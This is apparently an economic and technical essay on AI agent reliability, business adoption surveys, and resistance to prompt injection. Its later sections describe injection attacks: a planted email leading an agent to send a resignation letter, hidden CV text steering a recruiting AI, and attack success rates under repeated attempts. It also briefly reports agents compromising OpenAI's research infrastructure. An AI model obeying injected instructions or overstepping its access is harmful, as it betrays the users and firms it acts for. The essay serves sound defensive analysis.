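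Using a second agent as the checker may help less than expected. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying two agents' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A checker that also reads the smudged 3 as an 8 won't catch the error. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that in some hierarchies of agents, passing work down through more layers led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. Errors are also not random when an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

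### When to let an agent act alone

Whether 90% success is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Let V be the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure, and C the cost of running the agent. Letting it act without review is worthwhile only if

pV > (1 − p)L + C,

which means that p must exceed (L + C)/(V + L). Suppose a completed task is worth $50, a failure costs $500 and each run costs $5. Then p must exceed 505/550, or about 92%. The bar is high because one failure cancels the gain from ten successes.

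The AI doesn't need to be as reliable if the firm can undo mistakes or check the work cheaply. If the firm holds payments for a day so that it can cancel bad ones, a failure might cost only $50. Or the firm might pay $5 for a check that catches nine out of ten failures before they do any harm.

| Arrangement | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| No check, a failure costs $5,000 | 99.1% |
| No check, a failure costs $500 | 92% |
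| A $5 check catches 90% of failures, the rest cost $500 each | 60% |
| No check, but cancelling payments cuts the loss to $50 | 55% |

Cheap checking makes an agent worth using sooner, but it can also delay the point at which the agent is better left unchecked. Each check costs $5 and saves an average of $450 when the agent fails, so dropping the checks saves money only once the agent fails less than about 1.1% of the time. On these figures, the firm should start using the agent when it succeeds 60% of the time and have the clerk check its work until it succeeds nearly 99% of the time. This could explain why many firms use AI but seldom leave it unsupervised, even if they give other reasons in surveys.

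The rule also limits an agent to shorter tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was over two hours, but with a required success rate of 92%, it could have worked alone only on tasks of up to about 17 minutes according to Ord's model, or about seven minutes according to the curve through METR's two figures. These estimates assume that V and L stay the same as tasks get longer. In practice, a longer task is often worth more, and mistakes in it may cause larger losses.

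A firm also needs evidence that its agent is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, the firm needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. A firm that processes several hundred invoices a month could collect that evidence in about a month while the clerk still checks everything. For a task that comes up once a month, it would take 25 years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

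### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. They compared models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline help desk tasks. The help desk test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

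Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the help desk and barely at all on the general tasks, which are more open-ended and so may allow more ways to fail.

Some parts of reliability improved much more than others. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer of the help desk's rules. They most often broke the rule about charging or refunding the right amount, which is a problem for a firm that wants an agent to handle payments. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Models also got better at telling their successes from their failures on the help desk tasks, but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest did worse.

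Newer agents can fail less often than older ones without scoring higher on reliability. Rabanser and colleagues designed the scores to separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent can become much more useful while its score stays flat or falls. If its success rate on a task rises from 20% to 60%, its consistency score drops from 0.36 to 0.04 because its results have become harder to predict. The robustness score is a ratio, so it doesn't change when accuracy rises by the same proportion under normal and altered conditions. For the rule above, the plain success rate matters most, and it has improved. Predictability matters when the firm wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to the clerk, and progress on predictability is uneven. The researchers used only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, so other designs might have scored differently.

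### OpenAI's research agents

AI companies already rely heavily on agents that fail more often than they succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

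Average success rates hide wide differences between tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

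The figures for the two lengths are another check on Ord's model, in which doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If tasks in the longer group take about twice as long as those in the shorter group, success should have been about 5% in March and 21% in October. OpenAI's agents did considerably better in both months. The agents may have corrected some of their mistakes, or researchers may have given them only the long tasks they thought agents could manage.

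None of these averages comes near the 92% needed for the firm's unreviewed payments. Yet The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. The decision rule suggests this is because a researcher can test a piece of code and throw it away if it doesn't work, so most failures waste little more than computing time. An error rate too high for unreviewed payments may therefore hardly slow the use of agents in AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. If that is right, unreliability holds back customers more than developers, so it does less to limit the danger that worries people most.

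Failures inside an AI company can still delay development. Help Net Security reports that on July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy stopped for two weeks.

### Safety research or general capability

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from safety research. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing tasks better suited to delegation. Better models presumably account for much of the rest, but the completion rates don't separate the effects of different kinds of training.

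The pattern of progress suggests that errors have fallen mainly because of improvements in general capability. Newsroom America attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method is harder to apply to work that requires judgement, where models have done worse. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models on checkable tasks whether or not they employ safety researchers. Safety researchers have therefore probably sped up the removal of errors on long software tasks only a little, which weakens one premise of the acceleration argument.

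The best evidence for a larger contribution is that calibration and rule-following improved more than consistency did. Both are close to the goals of honesty and safety research, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them deliberately, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. Larger models also tended to be better calibrated, so some of the gain may be a by-product of capability. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with honesty training and one without, and comparing how many long tasks each completes.

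That comparison should also count how many failures each copy reports, because reporting them can make an agent profitable even if its success rate stays the same. With the same figures as before, an agent that succeeds 85% of the time loses the firm an average of $37.50 per task. If it reports two thirds of its failures before they do harm, and never raises a false alarm, only 5% of tasks cause a loss. The firm then gains an average of $12.50 per task, before paying the clerk to deal with the 10% that the agent hands back. Greenblatt's experience with Claude models suggests that agents could report some failures this way, since the models typically admitted to unfinished work when he asked.

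## What surveys and market behaviour say about errors as a barrier to adoption

If firms weigh the consequences of mistakes sensibly, many will buy AI that makes mistakes, use it where a mistake does little harm, and check its work everywhere else. Surveys of businesses allow a rough test of this, but their results depend on who answers and what answers they can choose from. Inaccuracy is the most common barrier in one survey and missing from others.

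### Britain's AI adoption surveys

The most detailed official evidence comes from two British telephone surveys. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* covers 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April 2026. An earlier wave, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research*, covers 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, interviewed between February and May 2025. In that wave, interviewers asked for whoever was responsible for technology, and only 9% of the businesses they called took part.

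*Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use doubled between the two survey waves, from 16% of businesses to 32%. It cites an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that develops its own AI, in which the share of businesses calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%. The share with no current plans fell less, from 29% to 24%. The growth in use therefore mostly matches the fall in the share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant. These are net changes, and the figures don't show why those businesses changed their minds.

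In the 2026 wave, 67% of AI users and 78% of those planning to use it named limited skills, expertise or understanding of what AI could do for them. Among non-users, 65% named the lack of a clear business case or proven return.

The 2025 wave gives a finer breakdown. Interviewers asked non-users "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" and asked users what had prevented them in the past. They then asked how significant each factor was. The last column below multiplies the results of the two questions to estimate the share of all businesses that had each barrier and considered it significant.

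| Barrier (2025) | Named it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |
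| Complex or missing data | 21% | 70% | 15% |

Across all businesses, having no use for AI mattered much more as a barrier than ethical concerns. The department's summary describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the 22% of businesses that named them.

When interviewers asked users what was limiting wider use of AI in their organisation, only 2% named data protection, and inaccuracy doesn't appear among the published answers. But in 100 longer interviews with businesses from the same survey, data security and the accuracy of AI's output were the most common challenges in using AI safely. Large firms tended to worry most about data, and smaller ones about accuracy. The survey's list of answers probably explains much of the difference between the survey and the interviews, so inaccuracy's absence from the published answers is weak evidence that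 errors don't matter.

Most of the businesses in the longer interviews said their doubts about trusting AI had not stopped or delayed their adoption of it. Instead, they checked its work. In the 2025 survey, 67% of users reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. Usually the person who had used the tool checked its output informally. Businesses that didn't check tended to use AI rarely, or for small jobs in ChatGPT that they didn't think needed checking.

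AI agents depend most on reliability, and only 7% of users had one in 2025, even though the survey's definition included older software that automates office routines. Among businesses that used or planned to use agents, 32% reported significant barriers to introducing them, compared with 18% for tools that generate text. These results are consistent with errors mattering more when AI acts than when it drafts, but agents are also newer and harder to install.

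### Official statistics from elsewhere

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a larger survey, which 38,637 businesses answered in June 2026. Among those with ten or more employees, AI use has risen from about 12% to 35% since late 2023. Asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months, 41% of these businesses reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was one of the most common answers, reaching about 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees, while 7% to 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size. Concerns about regulation and objections from employees were less common.

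In the same survey, only 10% of the AI-using businesses with ten or more employees use it extensively. The average user had 1.4 kinds of AI in late 2023 and has 1.6 now. Firms have found it easy to start using AI but have been slow to rely on it heavily. This is consistent with the idea that unreliability limits what they let AI do more than whether they buy it, but a shortage of skills or ideas would produce much the same figures.

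American data show similar caution. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Earlier figures aren't comparable because the bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" but since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Morris County EDC's reprint of the article). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses, from roughly a tenth of the businesses the bureau had approached. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks that people still do. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These results don't show why other firms don't use AI.

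The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat publishes reasons for not using AI, but it asked only firms that had considered it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, reports that 70% of these firms named a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection, while 18% said AI would not be useful. AI World adds that 38% named cost. The reported reasons again do not include inaccuracy.

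*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports smaller figures from the same data: 10.5% of firms with 50 to 249 employees named a lack of expertise, and 2.1% said AI was not useful. These are presumably shares of all firms, including those that use AI and those that have never considered it. The 2.1% therefore can't support Markeviciute's inference that most firms understand AI might be useful to them, because a firm that had never considered AI had no chance to call it useless.

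### Practitioners, pollsters and sellers

*Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents. According to TinyFish's *Adoption rate is a dashboard metric*, the survey found that the leading development challenge was getting agents to work consistently over time, and that 68% of the agents in production ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Errors compound over a long task, so keeping tasks short is a sensible way to use an agent that makes mistakes.

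These practitioners know much more about errors than a shopkeeper who answers a government survey by phone. But they aren't typical of businesses. They have already found a use for AI and have the skills to build with it, so the two most common barriers in the British survey hardly apply to them. Reliability may be their main barrier because they have overcome the others. If so, reliability will become a more common barrier as more firms reach the same stage.

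In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, small British businesses that use software named their top barriers to AI adoption. The reliability and accuracy of the technology came first with 65%, followed by data security and privacy with 51% and regulation with 33%. These results probably differ from the government's because respondents could choose accuracy from a list of answers, and because businesses that already use software find it easier to picture a use for AI. 80% of businesses with traditional software were satisfied with it, so many of those that named accuracy might not have switched even to a perfectly accurate AI system.

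In Denodo's survey of 850 executives, 67% of organisations struggled with data security and access controls for AI (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). Denodo sells data management software, so it has an interest in finding such barriers. Bluevine, which provides banking to small businesses, has less obvious reason to favour a particular answer. Its survey found that 82% of small-business owners had faced barriers to investing in AI, with data security and lack of trust among the main ones (Mousicos, 2026, *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns*).

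EY and KPMG both report that people want to keep control of AI. In a survey by EY (2026), British users wanted more control and transparency, and many wanted to know more clearly who is accountable for decisions made on their behalf. KPMG's *Making AI scale across the enterprise* reports that 37% of British organisations don't let agents access sensitive data without human oversight. Both consultancies profit from such concerns because they advise clients on controlling AI, but their findings are consistent with the government's figures on checking and Forrester's on unattended finance work. Their surveys are more useful as extra support for this pattern than as measurements of how large any barrier is.

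Estimates of the share of firms using AI depend on who is surveyed. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais found in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* that more than half of the firms responding to a British Chambers of Commerce survey in early 2026 used AI. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives that puts the British figure at 71%. It also found that 55% of employees use AI for work or education, some of them probably without their employer's knowledge. An employee can paste a customer's email into a chatbot without anyone at the firm having decided that the chatbot is accurate enough.

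### Why the barrier people name may not be the one that binds

A barrier is binding if removing it alone would change what a firm does. Surveys rarely include questions about this. Suppose 100 firms don't use AI, and 65 of them name inaccuracy as a barrier. If 50 of those 65 also have nobody who could set up the software, perfect accuracy would lead at most 15 firms to adopt AI.

Comparing users with non-users gives a rough idea of which barriers prevent adoption. In the 2025 British wave, 60% of users said limited skills had held them back in the past, and 59% of businesses with no plans to use AI said the same of the present. A barrier equally common in both groups can't explain much of the difference in adoption. Having no identified use looks more likely to prevent adoption, since it affected 81% of businesses with no plans but no more than 40% of users. The comparison isn't exact, because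 users were remembering an earlier time and their lack of skills may have been milder.

Differences between European countries are another reason not to take stated barriers literally. Markeviciute reports that firms in Denmark and Finland name a lack of expertise as a barrier more often than the average EU firm, although both countries normally lead in adoption. This is probably because more firms there have considered AI and discovered what they lack.

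The same thing could happen with errors. A firm that has never tried an agent has to guess, perhaps from news stories, how often it would make up a figure, while a firm that uses one finds out. Users might then complain about errors more than non-users do, even if errors are keeping the non-users away. In the British interviews, businesses without AI expressed less trust in it, but often because they didn't understand how it would work for them. Better accuracy wouldn't reassure such a business until it heard about the improvement and believed it.

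Errors can also be behind survey answers that don't mention them. Some interviewees complained that AI was poor value for money and, when asked more about this, gave inaccurate output as one of the reasons. If an agent saves the firm with the invoices $5 on each one but a clerk spends $6 worth of time checking it, the firm might truthfully answer that AI doesn't pay, or even that it has no use for AI. Errors could therefore be holding back some of the 65% of non-users who lacked a business case in 2026, but the published figures don't show how many.

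Firms seem better at predicting whether they will use AI than at explaining why. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what businesses told the Census Bureau with what happened later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But the reasons early users gave for adopting AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. The study looked at reasons for using AI, but the reasons firms give for avoiding it may be no more dependable.

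### What firms do when AI makes mistakes

AI adoption has grown even though models still present guesses as facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. British use of AI had already doubled by the spring, so the new users can't have been waiting for developers to solve this problem, though they may have been responding to partial improvements.

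This figure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model that knows more has fewer opportunities to guess. Suppose model A answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while model B answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. Model A gives about 18 false answers and model B about two. If declining to answer does no harm, model A is still the better choice as long as a false answer does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. That is often true for someone who can check each answer. Model B is much better for the firm with the invoices, because one bad payment could cancel the gain from ten good ones.

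Buyers therefore have good reasons to choose a model that guesses often, and many apparently do. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell to businesses on a large scale, although their models had the two highest rates of the four. This is some evidence that guessing on hard factual questions doesn't decide most purchases, but it doesn't show that buyers are indifferent to errors in general. A customer may choose a model for its coding, its price or an existing contract, and a model working from a firm's own documents relies less on recall of obscure facts. A better test would be for a developer to sell two versions of one model at the same price, differing only in how often they guess instead of declining to answer, and see which one customers use without supervision.

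Some firms hold back because of errors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports two clear cases from its 100 interviews. A transport business tried AI cameras on some of its trucks to detect people and moving objects, found the cameras unreliable, and didn't extend them to more trucks. Another business decided that a new AI product wasn't reliable enough to justify its price and is waiting to see whether it improves. For these two, better reliability might lead directly to a sale, as the acceleration argument predicts. But most of the businesses couldn't recall a case where worries about reliability, trust or safety had affected a decision to use AI. One small retailer was still using AI even though it complained that AI often got things wrong when answering on its behalf, which led to problems with refunds and false information.

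Interviews with current businesses probably miss some withdrawals, since a firm may drop an AI tool quietly or blame the cost. In both cases the product has to work well, because an undetected pedestrian could be killed and an expensive product must earn back its price. The retailer's mistakes were more frequent but easier to correct.

Bonney and colleagues found some of the highest rates of AI use in finance and in professional services, a sector that includes law firms and accountants, even though errors in these fields can do serious harm. People in these jobs work mainly with text and numbers, which suits AI, and can often check a draft before a client relies on it. When an expert is already paid to review the work, high stakes are less likely to stop a firm from adopting AI than to stop it from removing the expert.

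In medicine, claims that a tool is accurate can lead to its adoption even when they are wrong. For example, hospitals used Epic's sepsis tool, whose good results in internal tests proved misleading. Honest testing before the tool was sold would probably have slowed its adoption. Reliability research can therefore delay the use of a bad tool by exposing its errors, as well as speed up adoption by fixing errors.

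## Resistance to prompt injection as a condition for giving agents access

The surveys mostly concern accidental errors, which a firm can count and plan for. Prompt injection is deliberate, so an attacker who hides an instruction in an email can target the most valuable account and reword the instruction if the first attempt fails. A firm might therefore accept an agent that mistypes one invoice in a hundred but refuse to use one that a stranger can take over. Of all robustness research, work on prompt injection should be the most likely to make new uses of AI possible.

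### How a hidden instruction does harm

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same input. Developers therefore mark whether each part came from the user or from a tool, such as a web browser, and train the model not to follow instructions in the tool's output. The model learns this behavior in training, but nothing in the model enforces it.

The markers don't help if an employee copies an email into a chat window and asks for a summary. As Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, the email is then part of the user's message, so the model has to infer from the wording alone which sentences are the request.

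An attacker can normally steal money or data this way only if the agent reads text that outsiders can write, has access to something valuable, such as private files or a payment system, and can send information out or take actions. The invoice agent meets all three conditions. If it could only draft payments for the clerk to approve, an attacker would have to fool the clerk as well. Less serious harms can occur without all three. For example, hidden text in a CV can make a recruiter's AI recommend a bad candidate even if the AI can't send anything or make payments.

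One instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. Those agents may also be copies of the same model, which would make their failures correlated. Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 firms that use the same agent, and 0.2% of such attacks work on average. The average mailing would then lead to 20 thefts, but most wordings might fail at every firm, while an occasional one works at thousands until the developer changes the model.

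### Training a model to resist, or limiting what it can do

Developers can train a model to ignore hidden instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a second AI system as an attacker. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, sees in a simulator how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning, and revises the instruction several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one of these attacks, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

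*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack, because many of the attacks were repeats.

Anthropic also puts separate safeguards around its models. Programs it calls probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, an "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. Both can make mistakes, so they make a hijacking less likely but still possible.

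Limiting what an agent can do gives a firmer guarantee. An agent with no access to a bank account can't be tricked into moving money from it. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, and designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. Microsoft's FIDES system uses information-flow control, which tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules about what that data may influence. This protection doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack.

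These restrictions make an agent less useful, though how much less varies a lot between tasks. A logged-out agent can't sort its user's email, and someone who has to confirm 50 actions a day may stop reading them. But a firm could let its invoice agent pay only bank accounts already on file, and only when the amount matches an order. A hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent send money to a thief's account, and a clerk would handle only new suppliers and changed details. This works because invoices are predictable, but nobody can write such rules for an agent told to deal with whatever arrives in an inbox. Research on training models to resist prompt injection probably matters most for these general assistants, since firms can already protect many routine tasks with ordinary access rules.

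### What Anthropic has measured

An attack success rate can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ enormously.

Anthropic publishes how often prompt injection attacks succeed against its Claude models, with and without safeguards. In its browser test, professional attackers get ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments. VentureBeat reports that they hijacked Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards (about 406 of 1,290) and 0.5% with them (about six).

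Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that 3.7% of prompt injection attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 with auto mode, only one attempt succeeded. Better training made the newer model more resistant on its own, but in this test safeguards already stopped nearly all the attacks that would have succeeded against the older one.

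Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent might face, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Auto mode also covers only some products. VentureBeat warned in the spring that firms building their own agents through Anthropic's API did not get the safeguards behind the 0.5% figure.

The results for Opus 5 depend heavily on the kind of work. Each row below gives results without safeguards first and with them second.

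| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 13 of 40, then 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 1 of 14, then 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70%, then 0% | 11 of 129, then 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, only about one attempt in 200 succeeded in the coding test, but a persistent attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios. With probes on, that share fell to a tenth. The safeguarded figures can't be compared fairly across kinds of work, because the coding and screen tests used only probes while the browser test used the full auto mode.

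More capable models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but in 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. Developers can therefore make a model much harder to hijack without making it more intelligent, so research on resistance can satisfy Hendrycks's rule.

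### Repeated attempts

Anthropic also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection on a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other AI developers. In its 28 scenarios, attackers try to make the model do things such as leak private data or make unintended payments. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%.

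If the 15 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed against Opus 5 would be

1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0%.

The measured 2.0% is lower, and rounding doesn't explain the whole gap. Successful attacks are probably concentrated in certain scenarios. Suppose Opus 5 could withstand every attack in 27 of the 28 scenarios, but 5.6% of attacks worked in the other one. An attacker facing a random scenario would then succeed 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.1% with 15. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give 38% over 15 independent attempts, compared with a measured 20%.

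Because of this clustering, the firm's risk depends on whether processing its invoices is one of the safe tasks, which the average doesn't show.

Older Claude models did much worse against repeated attempts, although on different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt to hijack it succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

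Combining such figures into one trend would be misleading because the tests changed. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker, which succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Six months later, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 31.5%, but this test used professional human attackers and new environments. On the newer test, that was an improvement over an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, which had a rate of 50.7%.

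### Why fixed tests flatter defenses

Developers can train against the known attacks in a fixed test, or similar ones, so a model can score well and still be vulnerable to new attacks. Real attackers also adapt when an attack fails. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a "false sense of security", and it has dropped one benchmark on which its models were at or near the top score.

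The newer Gray Swan benchmark has some of the same weakness. Its 1,130 attacks came from an earlier competition-style search, and the organisers chose ones that worked on several models, without adapting them to Opus 5. In the coding test, the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios, but against older models. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that making hundreds of attempts risks detection.

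New tests can reveal vulnerabilities that older ones missed. In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a test that hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10.0% of test cases, plus or minus about four percentage points. The rate was the same for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. But Gray Swan's test also found Opus 5 harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, against which a third of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded. Opus 5 was ten times harder to hijack on Gray Swan's test and about three times harder on PromptArmor's.

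Buyers have trouble comparing models' resistance to prompt injection, because developers report different things. VentureBeat found that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. Meta tested its safeguards on a public benchmark, where they cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%. A developer can't gain many customers by improving resistance if buyers can't tell that its model is more resistant.

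### Whether anyone can solve the problem

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, The Decoder published an article about Anthropic's results with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article itself qualifies the headline, stressing that the result of zero successful attacks holds only with auto mode.

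The two claims are about different standards. OpenAI doubted that anyone can offer a guarantee, while Anthropic measured how often particular attackers succeeded. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) accepts both points. He considers prevention impossible in general but says that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objects that the research he cites doesn't prove that prevention is impossible, because it deals with jailbreaks, and that a future kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart instead of reading them in one stream.

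Events since then support OpenAI's caution. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser extension, within ten days that July. This was just before Opus 5 came out, so it isn't evidence against the newest defenses. But in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users had pasted in, even though it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. A clerk who pastes suppliers' emails into a chat window might be worse off with the newer model.

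OpenAI's comparison with scams also suggests that firms don't need a perfect defense. Fraudsters fool human clerks too, but firms still let clerks make payments, with precautions such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details.

Suppose one invoice email in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, a successful attack costs the firm $50,000, and dropping the clerk's check saves $5 per invoice. If attacks succeed 31.5% of the time, the firm loses an average of $15.75 per invoice without the check, so it should keep it. If they succeed 0.5% of the time, the firm loses 25 cents and can drop the check, leaving aside the agent's ordinary mistakes. Reducing the success rate further to 0.08% saves only another 21 cents per invoice.

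On these invented figures, the first improvement is the one that matters commercially, and safeguards had already achieved it in Anthropic's browser test by May. Further research would change the firm's decision only if attacks became much more common or more expensive for the firm, or if the firm didn't believe the measurements. It could reasonably disbelieve them, because results differ so widely between tests.

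### Whether access has followed resistance

If resistance to prompt injection were a condition for giving agents access, developers would widen an agent's permissions after its scores improved and hold back models whose scores got worse. There is a little evidence that they widen access after improvements. In November 2025, Anthropic launched a new version of its Claude browser extension, first released as a research preview, and reported that improved safeguards had cut the success rate of injection attempts against Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%. But the extension was already in use, and a company would naturally publish good results alongside a launch whether or not the launch depended on them.

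OpenAI did things in the opposite order with its Atlas browser, which it released in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a document could manipulate the browser's agent. OpenAI kept the agent available while it strengthened the defenses, even though it had said openly that the agent added to the security threat. It relied partly on limits, including a "Watch mode" in which the user has to confirm sensitive actions. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, doubted that the benefits justified the risk for everyday users.

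Developers have also released models that did worse on some injection tests than their predecessors. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score for known attacks on connectors fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Opus 4.8 resisted injection less well than Opus 4.7 in coding tasks, and Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor with pasted text. Each decline may have been too small to affect the decision to release, given the model's other improvements.

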